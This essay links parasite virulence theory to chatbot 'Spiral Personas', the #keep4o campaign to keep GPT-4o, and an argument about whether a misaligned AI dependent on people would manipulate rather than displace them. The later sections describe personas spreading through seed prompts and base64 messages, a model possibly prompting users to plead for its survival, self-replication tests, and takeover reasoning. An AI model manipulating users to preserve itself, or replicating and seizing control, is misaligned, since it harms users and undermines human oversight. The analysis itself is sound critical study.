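Virulence is therefore limited, but far from zero. If more hosts died of other causes, so that *u* rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the best virulence would double to 0.08, because a parasite gains less by preserving a host that will probably die soon anyway.

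At the optimum the parasite kills half the hosts it infects, whatever *u* and *c* are, because *b* rises with the square root of *v*. If *b* rose with the fourth root of *v*, the parasite would kill a quarter. If *b* rose in direct proportion to *v*, higher virulence would always be better for the parasite, because the faster transmission would outweigh the shorter infection. The parasite needs hosts in all three cases, but how much it spares them depends on how *b* rises with *v*.

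*S* multiplies every strain's success equally, as the number of prey does in Oliver's model, so it does not affect the best virulence once host numbers have settled. Early in an epidemic, however, the fastest-growing strain becomes the most common, even if each of its infections causes fewer new ones in total. In the example, the number of hosts infected with the best strain would at first grow by about 12 per cent a day. A strain with a *v* of 0.25 has an *R*₀ of only 1.7, but it would grow by 21 per cent a day. The best strain would overtake it later, when susceptible hosts became scarce.

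Myxoma virus in rabbits provided the first evidence for a trade-off. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and the original strain killed nearly all those it infected. Within a few years weaker strains had largely replaced it, but the most common of these still killed most infected rabbits. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* explains that biologists first described this as a trade-off between virulence and recovery. Rabbits recovered more slowly from the more virulent strains, which partly made up for the infections cut short by death.

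The theory is influential, but there is little direct evidence for it from other parasites. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, found few demonstrations of the trade-off and few experiments that measured the rates in the formula. They point out that the theory is better suited to predicting how virulence changes with circumstances than how virulent a given species will be.

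### What raises or lowers the best level

Illness can also slow a parasite's spread without killing the host, because a host too ill to move meets fewer others. Day shows that intermediate virulence can therefore be best for a parasite even if it never kills. The biologist Paul Ewald expected parasites carried by mosquitoes to be more virulent than those spread by direct contact, since a mosquito can bite a person who is too sick to get up. Day found that this is not necessarily so, because the two kinds of parasite also differ in when during an infection they spread most. Cressler and colleagues call the evidence equivocal.

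Transmission from parent to young, called vertical transmission, has a clearer effect. A parasite that spreads this way needs its host to survive and breed. If it had no other route, it would struggle to persist even if it did no harm. If infected mothers have as many young as healthy ones but infect only 90 per cent of them, the infected share of the population shrinks by a tenth every generation.

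Almost all vertically transmitted parasites can also spread between unrelated hosts. Models of such parasites predict lower virulence whichever route is more common, because as more hosts become infected, fewer are left to infect and the parasite depends more on its host's young. In experiments, virulence fell when researchers increased the share of vertical transmission and rose when they increased the share of transmission between unrelated hosts. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, the host plant also evolved more resistance, so the parasite may not be responsible for all of the reduction in harm.

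Selection protects only the hosts that pass the parasite on. Female insects transmit the bacterium *Wolbachia* in their eggs, but males do not pass it to their young. In some insects the bacterium kills the sons, which leaves more food for their infected sisters.

Competition between strains, however, favors more harm, because a strain that uses its host slowly may lose it to a faster rival. In the first example, suppose that a rival takes over the host at a rate of 0.04 a day, whatever the first strain does. This adds another way for the first strain's infection to end, so its best virulence rises from 0.04 to 0.08. Sharing a host with unrelated parasites therefore increases harm but, in Vickery and Poulin's models, reduces manipulation. One parasite's effort at manipulation benefits every parasite in the host, while the food a strain takes from the host benefits only that strain.

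### Parasites that kill or sterilise

Some parasites release their young only when the host dies, but they must still keep it alive for a while because they need time to grow. One is the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, which lives in water fleas (small freshwater crustaceans) and spreads by spores from their corpses. In *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, Ben‐Ami (2017) counted the spores in 938 infected fleas. Those that died early held few or none. Spore numbers levelled off among fleas that died at an intermediate age, then rose again to a higher peak among those that lived longest.

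A late killer does best on these figures, though they compare individual infected fleas, not strains bred to kill at different times. But a late killer runs a greater risk that something else will kill the flea first. Auld, Hall and colleagues found in *Predators and Patterns of Within-Host Growth* (2014) that the bacterium was rare in 32 lakes in Indiana and Michigan, while a fungus that produces far fewer spores was common in the same kind of flea. Fleas that die of either infection sink before they release spores into the open water. Midge larvae, however, swallow fleas whole and regurgitate the shell and the spores. They often eat a flea before the slow-growing bacterium has produced many spores, which gives the fungus an advantage.

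The team then bred both parasites under conditions that imitated heavier predation. The bacterium evolved to make spores sooner, but its maximum number of spores fell. The fungus did not change. Faster growth under heavier predation fits the formula, in which a larger *u* favours a parasite that exploits its host more quickly.

*Pasteuria* also sterilises the flea early in the infection. This does not in itself lower the bacterium's *R*₀, because the formula has no term for the host's offspring. Cressler and colleagues explain that, when hosts mix freely, a host's reproduction normally does not affect the success of the parasite inside it. A parasite with a low *v* can therefore still sterilise its host, as the barnacle *Sacculina* does.

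Biologists long supposed that parasites able to survive for a long time outside a host benefit less from keeping it alive. The idea is known as the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. In the simplest models, it fails once host numbers settle, because longer survival outside the host multiplies every strain's success by the same factor. It holds in several more detailed models, including those in which the parasite spreads only after its host dies.

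The evidence on the Curse of the Pharaoh hypothesis is mixed. Among 16 human respiratory infections, the more lethal ones lasted longer outside the body. Among 16 viruses that attack a gut bacterium, the more virulent ones broke down faster. Silva, King and Koella, in *Dissecting transmission to understand parasite evolution*, describe a mosquito parasite whose growth inside the host can reduce its survival outside, which would make it hard for the parasite to be both harmful and durable.

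### When being eaten conflicts with breeding

*Toxoplasma* can pass from a mother to her young as well as through cats, so when manipulation gets a female rodent eaten, the parasite loses the chance to infect any young she would have had. Lélu, Langlais and colleagues modelled this trade-off in *When should a trophically and vertically transmitted parasite manipulate its intermediate host?* (2013). They found that manipulation was most advantageous for virulent strains and during epidemics, and that the parasite should manipulate male rodents more strongly than females.

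A much simpler calculation gives a sense of why. Suppose that cats eat infected females at a rate *h*, that these females die of other causes at a rate *m*, and that they bear infected young at a rate *g* while they live. Let *a* be the average number of rodents that catch the parasite as a result of a cat eating one infected female. The parasite in one female can then expect this many new infections:

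(*ah* + *g*)/(*m* + *h*)

Raising *h* increases the total only if *a* is greater than *g*/*m*, the number of infected young she would bear in her lifetime if there were no cats. For example, if she would live five months without cats and bear two infected young a month, a cat eating her must lead to more than ten new infections for manipulation to increase the total. A virulent strain that halved her life expectancy would lower the threshold to five.

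A male rodent bears no young for the parasite to infect, so the parasite benefits from manipulating him if doing so gives it almost any chance of infecting a cat. During an epidemic *a* is larger, because more cats and rodents are still uninfected. A cat normally sheds large numbers of oocysts only after its first infection, so the parasite gains little from reaching a cat that is already infected.

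Experiments on rodents of both sexes could test the prediction about males and females, but Boillat and colleagues used only male mice. The parasite persisted without cats in Webster's rat colony, which suggests that vertical transmission may matter a good deal.

Wang and Jiang (2023), in *Virulence evolution of Toxoplasma gondii within a multi‐host system*, instead examined how virulence evolves when cats catch infected mice more often than uninfected ones. As this difference in predation grew, virulence first fell and then rose. At first the parasite gains from keeping mice alive until a cat catches them. When predation is heavy, few mice live long enough to pass the parasite to many young, so it gains less by sparing them. More vertical transmission lowered virulence, and letting several strains infect one animal raised it, as the general theory predicts. But they also assumed that harmful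 strains survive longer outside the host, which did not hold for the gut viruses or the mosquito parasite.

Some strains of *Toxoplasma* kill laboratory mice before cysts can form, which ends the parasite's life cycle and looks self-defeating. *Reciprocal virulence and resistance polymorphism* (Lilue, Müller and colleagues, 2013) reports that certain wild mice carry gene variants that let them survive such strains. A strain's virulence therefore depends on the mouse, and a strain that kills laboratory mice too soon may do well in the wild.

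### Whether dependence protects the host population

These results all concern the harm a parasite does to an individual host. When hosts mix freely, selection does not lead parasites to hold back in order to keep enough hosts alive for their descendants. A strain that spares hosts leaves them available to every strain, so a harsher one can use them and spread.

The formula even suggests that selection favors the strain that can persist on the fewest susceptible hosts, and so leaves as few of them as possible. An infection holds steady when each infected host causes one new infection. In a population of 1,000 susceptible hosts, a strain with an *R*₀ of 2.5 reaches that point when 400 remain. The milder and harsher strains with an *R*₀ of 2.0 need 500, so they cannot persist once the best strain has reduced the number to 400.

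The same arithmetic explains why the host population usually survives. When susceptible hosts fall below 400, each infected host causes fewer than one new infection on average, so the parasite declines. Its need for hosts has not made it any gentler. If transmission doesn't fall as susceptible hosts become scarce, the parasite can drive its host extinct.

Scarcity protects a host species less if transmission does not fall as its numbers drop. Animals that gather to breed may meet as many partners in a population of 50 as in one of 5,000, so an infection that spreads through these meetings can spread just as fast. Scarcity also fails to protect the species if the parasite has another host that tolerates it, because infections keep arriving from that host however rare the first becomes. A parasite that survives for a long time outside a host can likewise keep infecting the remaining animals,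 at least until the leftover parasites die. A small population may die out without any of these conditions, because an outbreak, or a hard winter after one, can kill the last few animals before the infection fades.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* meets most of these conditions. It infects the skin of amphibians and disturbs their salt balance, which can stop the heart. It infects hundreds of species, and some, such as the American bullfrog, often carry it without falling ill. Tadpoles usually survive infection because the fungus attacks only their mouthparts. Mountain yellow-legged frogs in California can spend several years as tadpoles, so the young can keep the fungus in a lake while the adults die. Its swimming spores can also live for weeks in water, and many frogs gather in ponds to breed.

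In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that the chytrid fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Other researchers replied that they could not reproduce these figures from the published data. The exact number is doubtful, but few biologists dispute that the fungus has wiped out many populations and probably some species.

Some frog populations in Panama later began to recover. Jamie Voyles and colleagues reported in 2018 that the fungus there had not become milder, but the frogs' skin secretions had become better at inhibiting it. The old belief predicts the opposite, that the fungus would change rather than the frogs.

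Selection can favour restraint if a strain's descendants suffer when it uses up its hosts. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment in which highly virulent parasites that spread between unrelated hosts dominated when the hosts were well mixed. When the population was divided into clusters, uninfected hosts were harder to reach, and milder parasites that passed from parent to young dominated.

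### Manipulation that steadies host numbers

Manipulation also endangers the host population by increasing deaths from predation. Fenton and Rands, like Oliver, found that it could make predator and prey numbers swing widely. Rogawa, Ogata and Mougi (2018), in *Parasite transmission between trophic levels stabilizes predator–prey interaction*, found that strong manipulation had the opposite effect. They modelled infected and uninfected prey and predators, and let manipulation multiply the rate at which predators catch infected prey. Numbers settled without the parasite. A parasite that did not manipulate set off cycles, and strong manipulation damped them.

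The result depends on whether infected predators can breed. If they can, predators that eat more infected prey have more young, which keeps the prey in check. If infection makes predators sterile, extra prey leads to more infected predators but few births. The prey population then grows for longer before predators limit it, and population sizes fluctuate. Fenton and Rands had assumed that infected predators were sterile, but Rogawa and colleagues found that even a very low rate of breeding was enough to restore the steadying effect. They knew of no evidence that such parasites sterilise the predators they mature in, which favours their model, though they called for systematic comparisons of breeding in infected and uninfected animals.

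They also modelled parasites that manipulate the predator itself, as hairworms do when they send crickets into water. If predators died quickly of other causes, manipulation stabilised population numbers. If predators lived long, moderate manipulation could destabilise the numbers, and only strong manipulation stabilised them again.

Rogawa and colleagues suggest that manipulation is a way for parasite populations to coexist permanently with their hosts. But they fixed the strength of manipulation rather than letting it evolve. Steadier host numbers would benefit parasites that don't manipulate just as much, so this benefit could not by itself make manipulation spread. It may still affect which species biologists find today, because manipulating parasites that wiped out their only hosts would have died out with them.

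## Chatbot personas whose users spread and defend them

In 2025 writers began to apply the biology of parasites to chatbots. A chatbot produces no text until someone writes to it, so any character it plays lasts only as long as people keep prompting it. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who also posted such a character's writings across the internet, published instructions for recreating it and campaigned for its rights.

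### Spiral Personas

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same model can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, a pirate or an oracle, and AI researchers call such a character a persona. Lopez looked for unusual personas by reading hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on the discussion site Reddit. She didn't use AI tools, in case they sabotaged the search. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000. If about 800 million people use ChatGPT, as she assumed, that is one case for every 80,000 to 400,000 users.

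In these cases the chatbot wrote as a being that had become self-aware. Its messages kept returning to spirals, recursion (a process that feeds its results back into itself) and a quasi-religious outlook known as Spiralism. Lopez named the characters Spiral Personas. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, OpenAI's default ChatGPT model from May 2024 to August 2025. She found almost no similar cases before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. She suspects that a 27 March update to GPT-4o triggered the surge. Users also attributed it to a feature that let ChatGPT draw on their past conversations, but OpenAI released that feature on 10 April, after the surge had begun.

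A typical case went through several stages, though their order and timing varied. In April the user announced that the chatbot had "awakened". In May the user and the persona introduced themselves on Reddit as a pair, or "dyad". Posts about the user's earlier interests then tapered off, and the chatbot wrote most of what the account posted. In June the pair took up a project. By July some accounts carried almost nothing but AI-written text, and users were copying messages back and forth so that two chatbots could converse. One exchange switched to base64, a code that people cannot read at sight, so the users may not have known what they were pasting. When Lopez decoded it, she found rules against violence and a schedule for spreading the persona on social media.

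Many projects helped to spread the personas. Users posted "seeds", short prompts that lead a chatbot to produce a Spiral Persona. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o, and about half worked. "Spores" are longer texts that define a particular persona, so that its user can restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's chatbot. Other users founded discussion groups, wrote bills of rights for AI or published manifestos, some with the stated aim of teaching Spiralism to future models. *Parasitic AI*, an update Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI in March 2026, reports that a project appeared in about 30 per cent of cases.

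Lopez searched public posts, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because people who kept their personas to themselves are missing. The true total could be much higher than her guess, and because people with something to promote are easier to find, the true share with projects could be lower than 30 per cent. She had no comparison group, so her apparent risk factors, which include heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, may only describe the people who post in such forums. She also saw few complete conversations and did not interview the users.

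The evidence of harm is weaker still. Lopez first wrote that most cases were clearly parasitic, but when a reader asked for data, she replied that she had overstated this and edited the article. The CivAI version still says that most of the personas seem harmful, because they encourage false beliefs, push users towards mania and make them addicted to the chatbot. It supports this only with individual accounts.

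One reader of the original article described a similar experience that lasted from April to late June 2025. The reader passed transcripts between several chatbots, hardly ate or slept, and felt invincible. A short text distilled from the conversations then produced the same persona in models from several companies. When another commenter pointed out that the symptoms matched a manic episode, the reader largely agreed. An account like this cannot show whether the chatbot brought on the mania or the mania led to the long conversations.

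### The campaign for GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time did not bring it back. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). With hundreds of millions of users on ChatGPT, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits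 that mentioned it.

The campaigners were a much broader group than Lopez's dyads. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some posts did both, and most did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief. Lai also argues that users protested partly because OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. Posts about lost choice did tend to use the language of rights, but this association cannot show what caused the protest.

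Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts in several languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. The reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o included their relationship with it and their judgement that its replacements were inadequate. Some users may therefore simply have been defending a product that suited them, as customers often do.

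An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the private messages asking him to bring back GPT-4o were "clearly written by 4o". This fits the parasite comparison better, since it might mean that the model was prompting its users to plead for it. But people who used GPT-4o for all their writing would also have used it for a complaint, so the messages alone cannot show whether the idea came from the model or the user.

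Lopez at first attributed the campaign's success to luck. She later became less sure, and pointed out that future models will learn from accounts of the campaign that the tactic works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's related concern that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its removal.

### Treating the text as the parasite

Natural selection acts on a parasite's genes, which pass to its offspring, but it is less clear what it acts on in the case of a chatbot. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that what reproduces is the pattern of information in the seeds, spores and conversations. The persona is then more like a symptom, appearing in a model exposed to the pattern just as strange behaviour appears in an infected ant. Douglas compares the pattern to a virus, which cannot act on its own.

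A friendly persona is therefore poor evidence that the pattern behind it is harmless. A persona that sincerely expresses goodwill could spread a pattern that harms its users, if its goodwill makes people more willing to pass the pattern on. Apparent distress could have the same effect, and Douglas suggests that selection might favour personas that seem to suffer when a conversation ends, whether or not they do.

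Douglas then borrows the idea that the way a parasite spreads affects how much harm it does, and describes four routes.

| Route | How the pattern spreads | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | One user returns to the persona for weeks or months | Low, because the user must keep coming back |
| Posting online | Users publish seeds and recruit others | Higher, though visibly unwell users may recruit fewer people |
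| Training data | Later models learn from text that users posted | Potentially highest, because the user need only post it |
| Between AI systems | Chatbots pass messages to one another | Uncertain, because nothing selects for sparing users |

The first row needs a qualification, because a persona that stays with one user for a year has survived but has not necessarily spread. The analogy works better if each new conversation counts as a new host. The user is then like a mosquito that carries the persona from one conversation to the next, and the persona benefits if the user stays well enough to do so.

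The second and third rows rely on the claims that parasites do more harm when a vector carries them or when they can survive outside a host. Biologists have found mixed evidence for both.

Text can persist through training data, although it may change on the way. "Sydney" was a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in early 2023. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers recreated a version of it in 12 models by telling each one that it was Sydney. Most of the models had been trained after the original became famous. The researchers note that the result may not closely match the original, because much of what the models learned about Sydney came from other people's writing.

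### What happened to the prediction

The first of Douglas's several predictions, chosen as the easiest to prove wrong, was that selection should produce distinct strains within about a year. Some would be suited to long private relationships, and others to rapid spread on particular sites or among particular kinds of people. If the personas still had much the same themes, behaviour and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Individual personas that combined several routes of spread would also count against the parasite comparison.

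Douglas expected that behaviour that helps the pattern spread, such as asking for continued existence, would persist as the pattern moved between models, while decorative features such as spirals would change more easily. Douglas also expected subtler personas to appear within months if AI companies tried to suppress the existing ones.

The evidence available by October 2026 is indirect, and most of it goes against the idea of specialised strains. CivAI's account of March 2026 describes the same spirals, seeds and spores as Lopez's original. However, it appeared too early to settle a prediction about the end of the year, and it doesn't show whether new types were emerging elsewhere. Lopez also reported in 2025 that users often combined several kinds of project, which looks more like mixing than specialisation, though specialised strains might have needed more time to develop.

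The phenomenon may also have shrunk too much for a fair test. About half the accounts that Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after August 2025, and a commenter on Douglas's article thought new cases had largely ended once GPT-4o was gone. Douglas had already written that if few people were affected, the pattern might pass through too few generations for strains to appear, and that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting what happens next.

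### Whether selection is at work

Another commenter on Douglas's article objected that chatbots do not evolve by natural selection. Developers produce a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well and gives answers that score highly. Copies of the finished model are identical, so selection has no variation to act on.

This is a strong objection to treating the model as the parasite, but not to treating the text as one. Users edit seeds and chatbots rewrite them, so versions differ, and some spread further than others. Selection also requires the versions to pass on their differences. A comment on Lopez's article compares a seed to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold the same way. A prion transmits little information because the other proteins could already take that shape. Likewise, a seed may only trigger a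 state that the model can enter anyway, in which case improving the seed's wording would hardly change the persona.

Several observations support the prion view. According to CivAI, the personas usually seemed to arise without a seed, and GPT-4o took up the themes with little prompting. The AI company Anthropic found that conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4 also tended to drift towards mysticism, and one exchange was full of spiral symbols. Lopez knew of users who were upset to find that others had the same supposedly private insights. They suspected copying, but she took the overlap as a sign that the themes had arisen independently.

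Suppose that *s* personas arise spontaneously, and that each persona leads on average to *R* others through seeds and spores. If *R* is below 1, the total eventually reaches *s*/(1 − *R*), and seeds and spores account for a share *R* of it. With an *R* of 0.1, 100 spontaneous cases become about 111. At any *R* below 1, the pattern dies out if the model that produces the spontaneous cases disappears, but above 1 it keeps spreading without that model.

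If new cases mostly stopped once GPT-4o was no longer available, *R* was probably below 1 in the models that remained. It might have been higher while GPT-4o was available, since Lopez found that this model sustained the personas more easily than others. To measure *R*, researchers would need to trace new personas back to the seeds that produced them. They could also test inheritance directly by giving the same model many different seeds and checking whether each persona resembled its own seed more than it resembled the other seeds.

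### Misguided altruism and the company's interest

The commenter nostalgebraist objected to the word "parasitic" for a different reason. Many users apparently believed they were helping sentient beings in trouble, and someone who believed that would naturally post odd texts on Reddit. On this view the behaviour is misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that treats scripture as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe.

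Lopez replied that users' motives are irrelevant to whether the personas behave as parasites, since an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy too. She also thought that many users acted out of an inflated sense of self-importance, which the chatbot had created and reinforced. Other commenters argued that such people often felt that way already.

Her reply is right about the definition, since a reed warbler that willingly feeds a cuckoo is still a host. But nostalgebraist is right that any explanation should include the users' beliefs. If a seed spreads because people believe the persona is conscious, changing that belief should slow the seed's spread, and a theory that ignores belief cannot predict which texts will spread.

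Lopez uses "parasitic" only for relationships that harm the user, and accepts that some people's relationships with personas are harmless friendships. She considers whether the personas act deliberately, or even aim at a takeover, but thinks the parasitism most likely emerged without malice. Another commenter worried that the label would lead people to dismiss any AI that claims to be conscious. Lopez answered that such claims alone would not make a persona parasitic.

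The company may also be the one that benefits, rather than any persona or text. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, and Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22 per cent on the day the company announced GPT-4o. That was almost a year before the surge in Spiral Personas, so it shows only that the model was popular. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, it gave attached users a reason to subscribe. Yet the company later retired the model against their wishes, and the lawsuits show that attachment could also be a liability. OpenAI probably gained from users' attachment in general but had little to gain from seeds and manifestos.

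### A mathematical test for a parasitic chatbot

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, study the question through flows of information, simulating a user, a chatbot and the user's surroundings as three players in a game with random elements. Each player is in one of two states; the user, for example, either knows a task well or does not. The user can learn by asking the chatbot, and the players' states influence one another from round to round.

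Hu-Bolz and Stovold then calculate three quantities. Entropy measures how unpredictable a player's state is. Mutual information measures how much one player's state reveals about the other's. Transfer entropy from one player to the other measures how much the first player's past helps predict the second's next state, beyond what the second's own past reveals. They treat high transfer entropy from user to chatbot, with almost none in return, as the sign of parasitism. In one simulation the chatbot's entropy fell while the user's stayed high, which they interpret as the chatbot using information from the user to make itself more predictable.

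This result comes partly from the simulation's settings. Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose settings under which the chatbot barely influenced the user, so little information could flow from chatbot to user. They also say they have not yet calibrated the model with data from real people.

Even with such data, the test would not detect the cases Lopez described. It is meant to detect a chatbot that learns from users without affecting them, but a Spiral Persona appears to affect its user a great deal. Hu-Bolz and Stovold's parasite is more like a tapeworm, which feeds on its host without manipulating it. Their test also does not measure harm, so a user who loses nothing by sharing information would count as a host.

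### Applying the biological criteria

A persona manipulates its user only if it causes the change in behaviour. People already drawn to mysticism may have sought out the personas, just as animals infected in the wild may have behaved differently before infection. Changes in long-standing Reddit accounts suggest some effect, as does the drop in activity after August 2025, which resembles crickets' return to normal once their hairworm has left. But enthusiasms fade anyway, and GPT-4o was back within days for users who paid. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use seeds could settle the matter. Lopez considered one but doubted it would work, because the warning that ethics would require might deter or protect the people most likely to be affected.

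Poulin's four conditions give mixed results. Founding a discussion group and relaying coded messages are complex acts, but people do such things for many causes without any parasite. Seeds are well suited to spreading a persona, but that is weak evidence of selection because a user or a chatbot could have written them for that purpose. Similar personas have appeared in models from different companies, but those models learned from much of the same text, so they are not independent lineages.

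The best evidence for the fourth condition, a gain in fitness, is that users' protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. But nothing suggests that earlier models had survived in the same way and passed the trait on to GPT-4o. Its ability to inspire loyalty more likely came from training that rewarded answers people liked. Its effect on users therefore resembles the slowness that makes some fish easier for herons to catch, because it helped the model persist but did not evolve for that purpose.

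## The argument that a dependent AI would manipulate humans rather than displace them

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six extra months because its users protested. Nothing suggests that the model planned this, but a more capable AI might seek such support deliberately. Many parasites keep their hosts alive and working, and an AI that needed people might have reason to do the same. If so, it would be more likely to manipulate people than to displace them by removing them and taking over their resources.

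The argument concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want. It has five steps:

1. An AI now needs things that only people supply, such as chips, electricity, repairs and money.
2. An AI that removed people before it had substitutes for them would bring about its own end.
3. Getting people to provide these things costs an AI less, and risks less, than using force.
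4. While it depends on people, a misaligned AI is therefore more likely to induce them to provide for it than to displace them.
5. The dependence will last long enough for this to matter.

### What AI still needs from people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test of whether AI still depends on people. She would call AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, maintain buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips, using robots that they could also build and mend. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly lack these abilities.

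In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, did not dispute the figure. Cotra wanted someone to map which steps of AI production people still carry out.

Chips are one of the harder things to replace. Google and other companies design their own, but Cotra described the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck in making them. Lee pointed out that much of what TSMC's engineers know, such as which settings keep a particular machine working, isn't in any textbook. He thought that if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

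Robots cannot yet take over this work either. Companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but both debaters think they are far less useful than human workers. Cotra suspects that software limits the robots more than hardware does. Lee puts more weight on their clumsy hands and need for frequent repairs.

AI has come further in copying itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but these tests used controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute considers success in real conditions unlikely for now, partly because models struggle to get into new computers and keep their access. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate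 spontaneously.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes newer experiments that the AI company Anthropic reported on 12 October 2026. They tested whether AI models could spread between cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it when the researchers removed some security barriers. Anthropic estimated that small models could complete it unaided by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Anthropic also said that no fully autonomous replicator exists yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

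A model that spread this way would no longer need its developer. It would still need people to make the devices, plug them in and pay for the electricity, but it would not need their consent. It would be closer to a tapeworm in the gut than to a begging cuckoo chick. An AI could therefore depend on people without having to influence them.

### Which people an AI would have to spare

Cotra agrees with the argument's second step, saying that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". But this gives an AI a reason to spare only the people it needs. If it needed 80 million people, that would be about 1 per cent of the world's population. The true number would be larger, because chip engineers and miners need farmers, doctors and teachers, but it would still leave out many people.

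The number of people an AI depends on may also shrink. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee thought an AI might one day run a society this way, but with tens of millions of people. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. Cotra replied that it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, because an AI that needs only thousands or hundreds of people could get by with a few willing defectors or people it had coerced.

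Any protection that people get from an AI's dependence on them could extend to only some people, much as the bacterium *Wolbachia* kills sons but spares daughters in some insects.

An AI might also misjudge what it needs. It could know every textbook on chip-making and still lack the unwritten knowledge that Lee describes, without realising it. When a parasite strain kills its hosts too soon, milder strains can take its place. But if one AI controlled everything and killed people too early, no better-informed rival would be left to take over, and its own failure would come too late to save them.

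The second step also assumes that AI is a single agent that wants to survive. An AI whose goal was to finish one short task might have no reason to preserve itself afterwards. If several rival systems relied on the same people, none would gain much from restraint unless the others also held back, and the same is true of competing parasites. AI systems might avoid this problem if they could make and enforce agreements with one another.

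### Persuasion, payment and force

Whether it is easier to win people over than to force them depends partly on how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. Their opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

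Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims.

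Another of the experiments measured real donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and compared them with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. After chatting with a canvasser or the AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

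These effects faded. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the other experiments, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. An AI that relied on persuasion would therefore have to keep talking to its supporters, as the Spiral Personas did with theirs.

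The results show that AI can cheaply persuade people to give small sums to a good cause. They are much weaker evidence that it could persuade people to provide for an AI against their own interests. The participants had volunteered to chat, only pennies were at stake, and the money went to children. The AI was not trying to persuade an engineer to disobey an employer, or a government to leave a dangerous system running. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI may not be able to reach the people it is meant to persuade.

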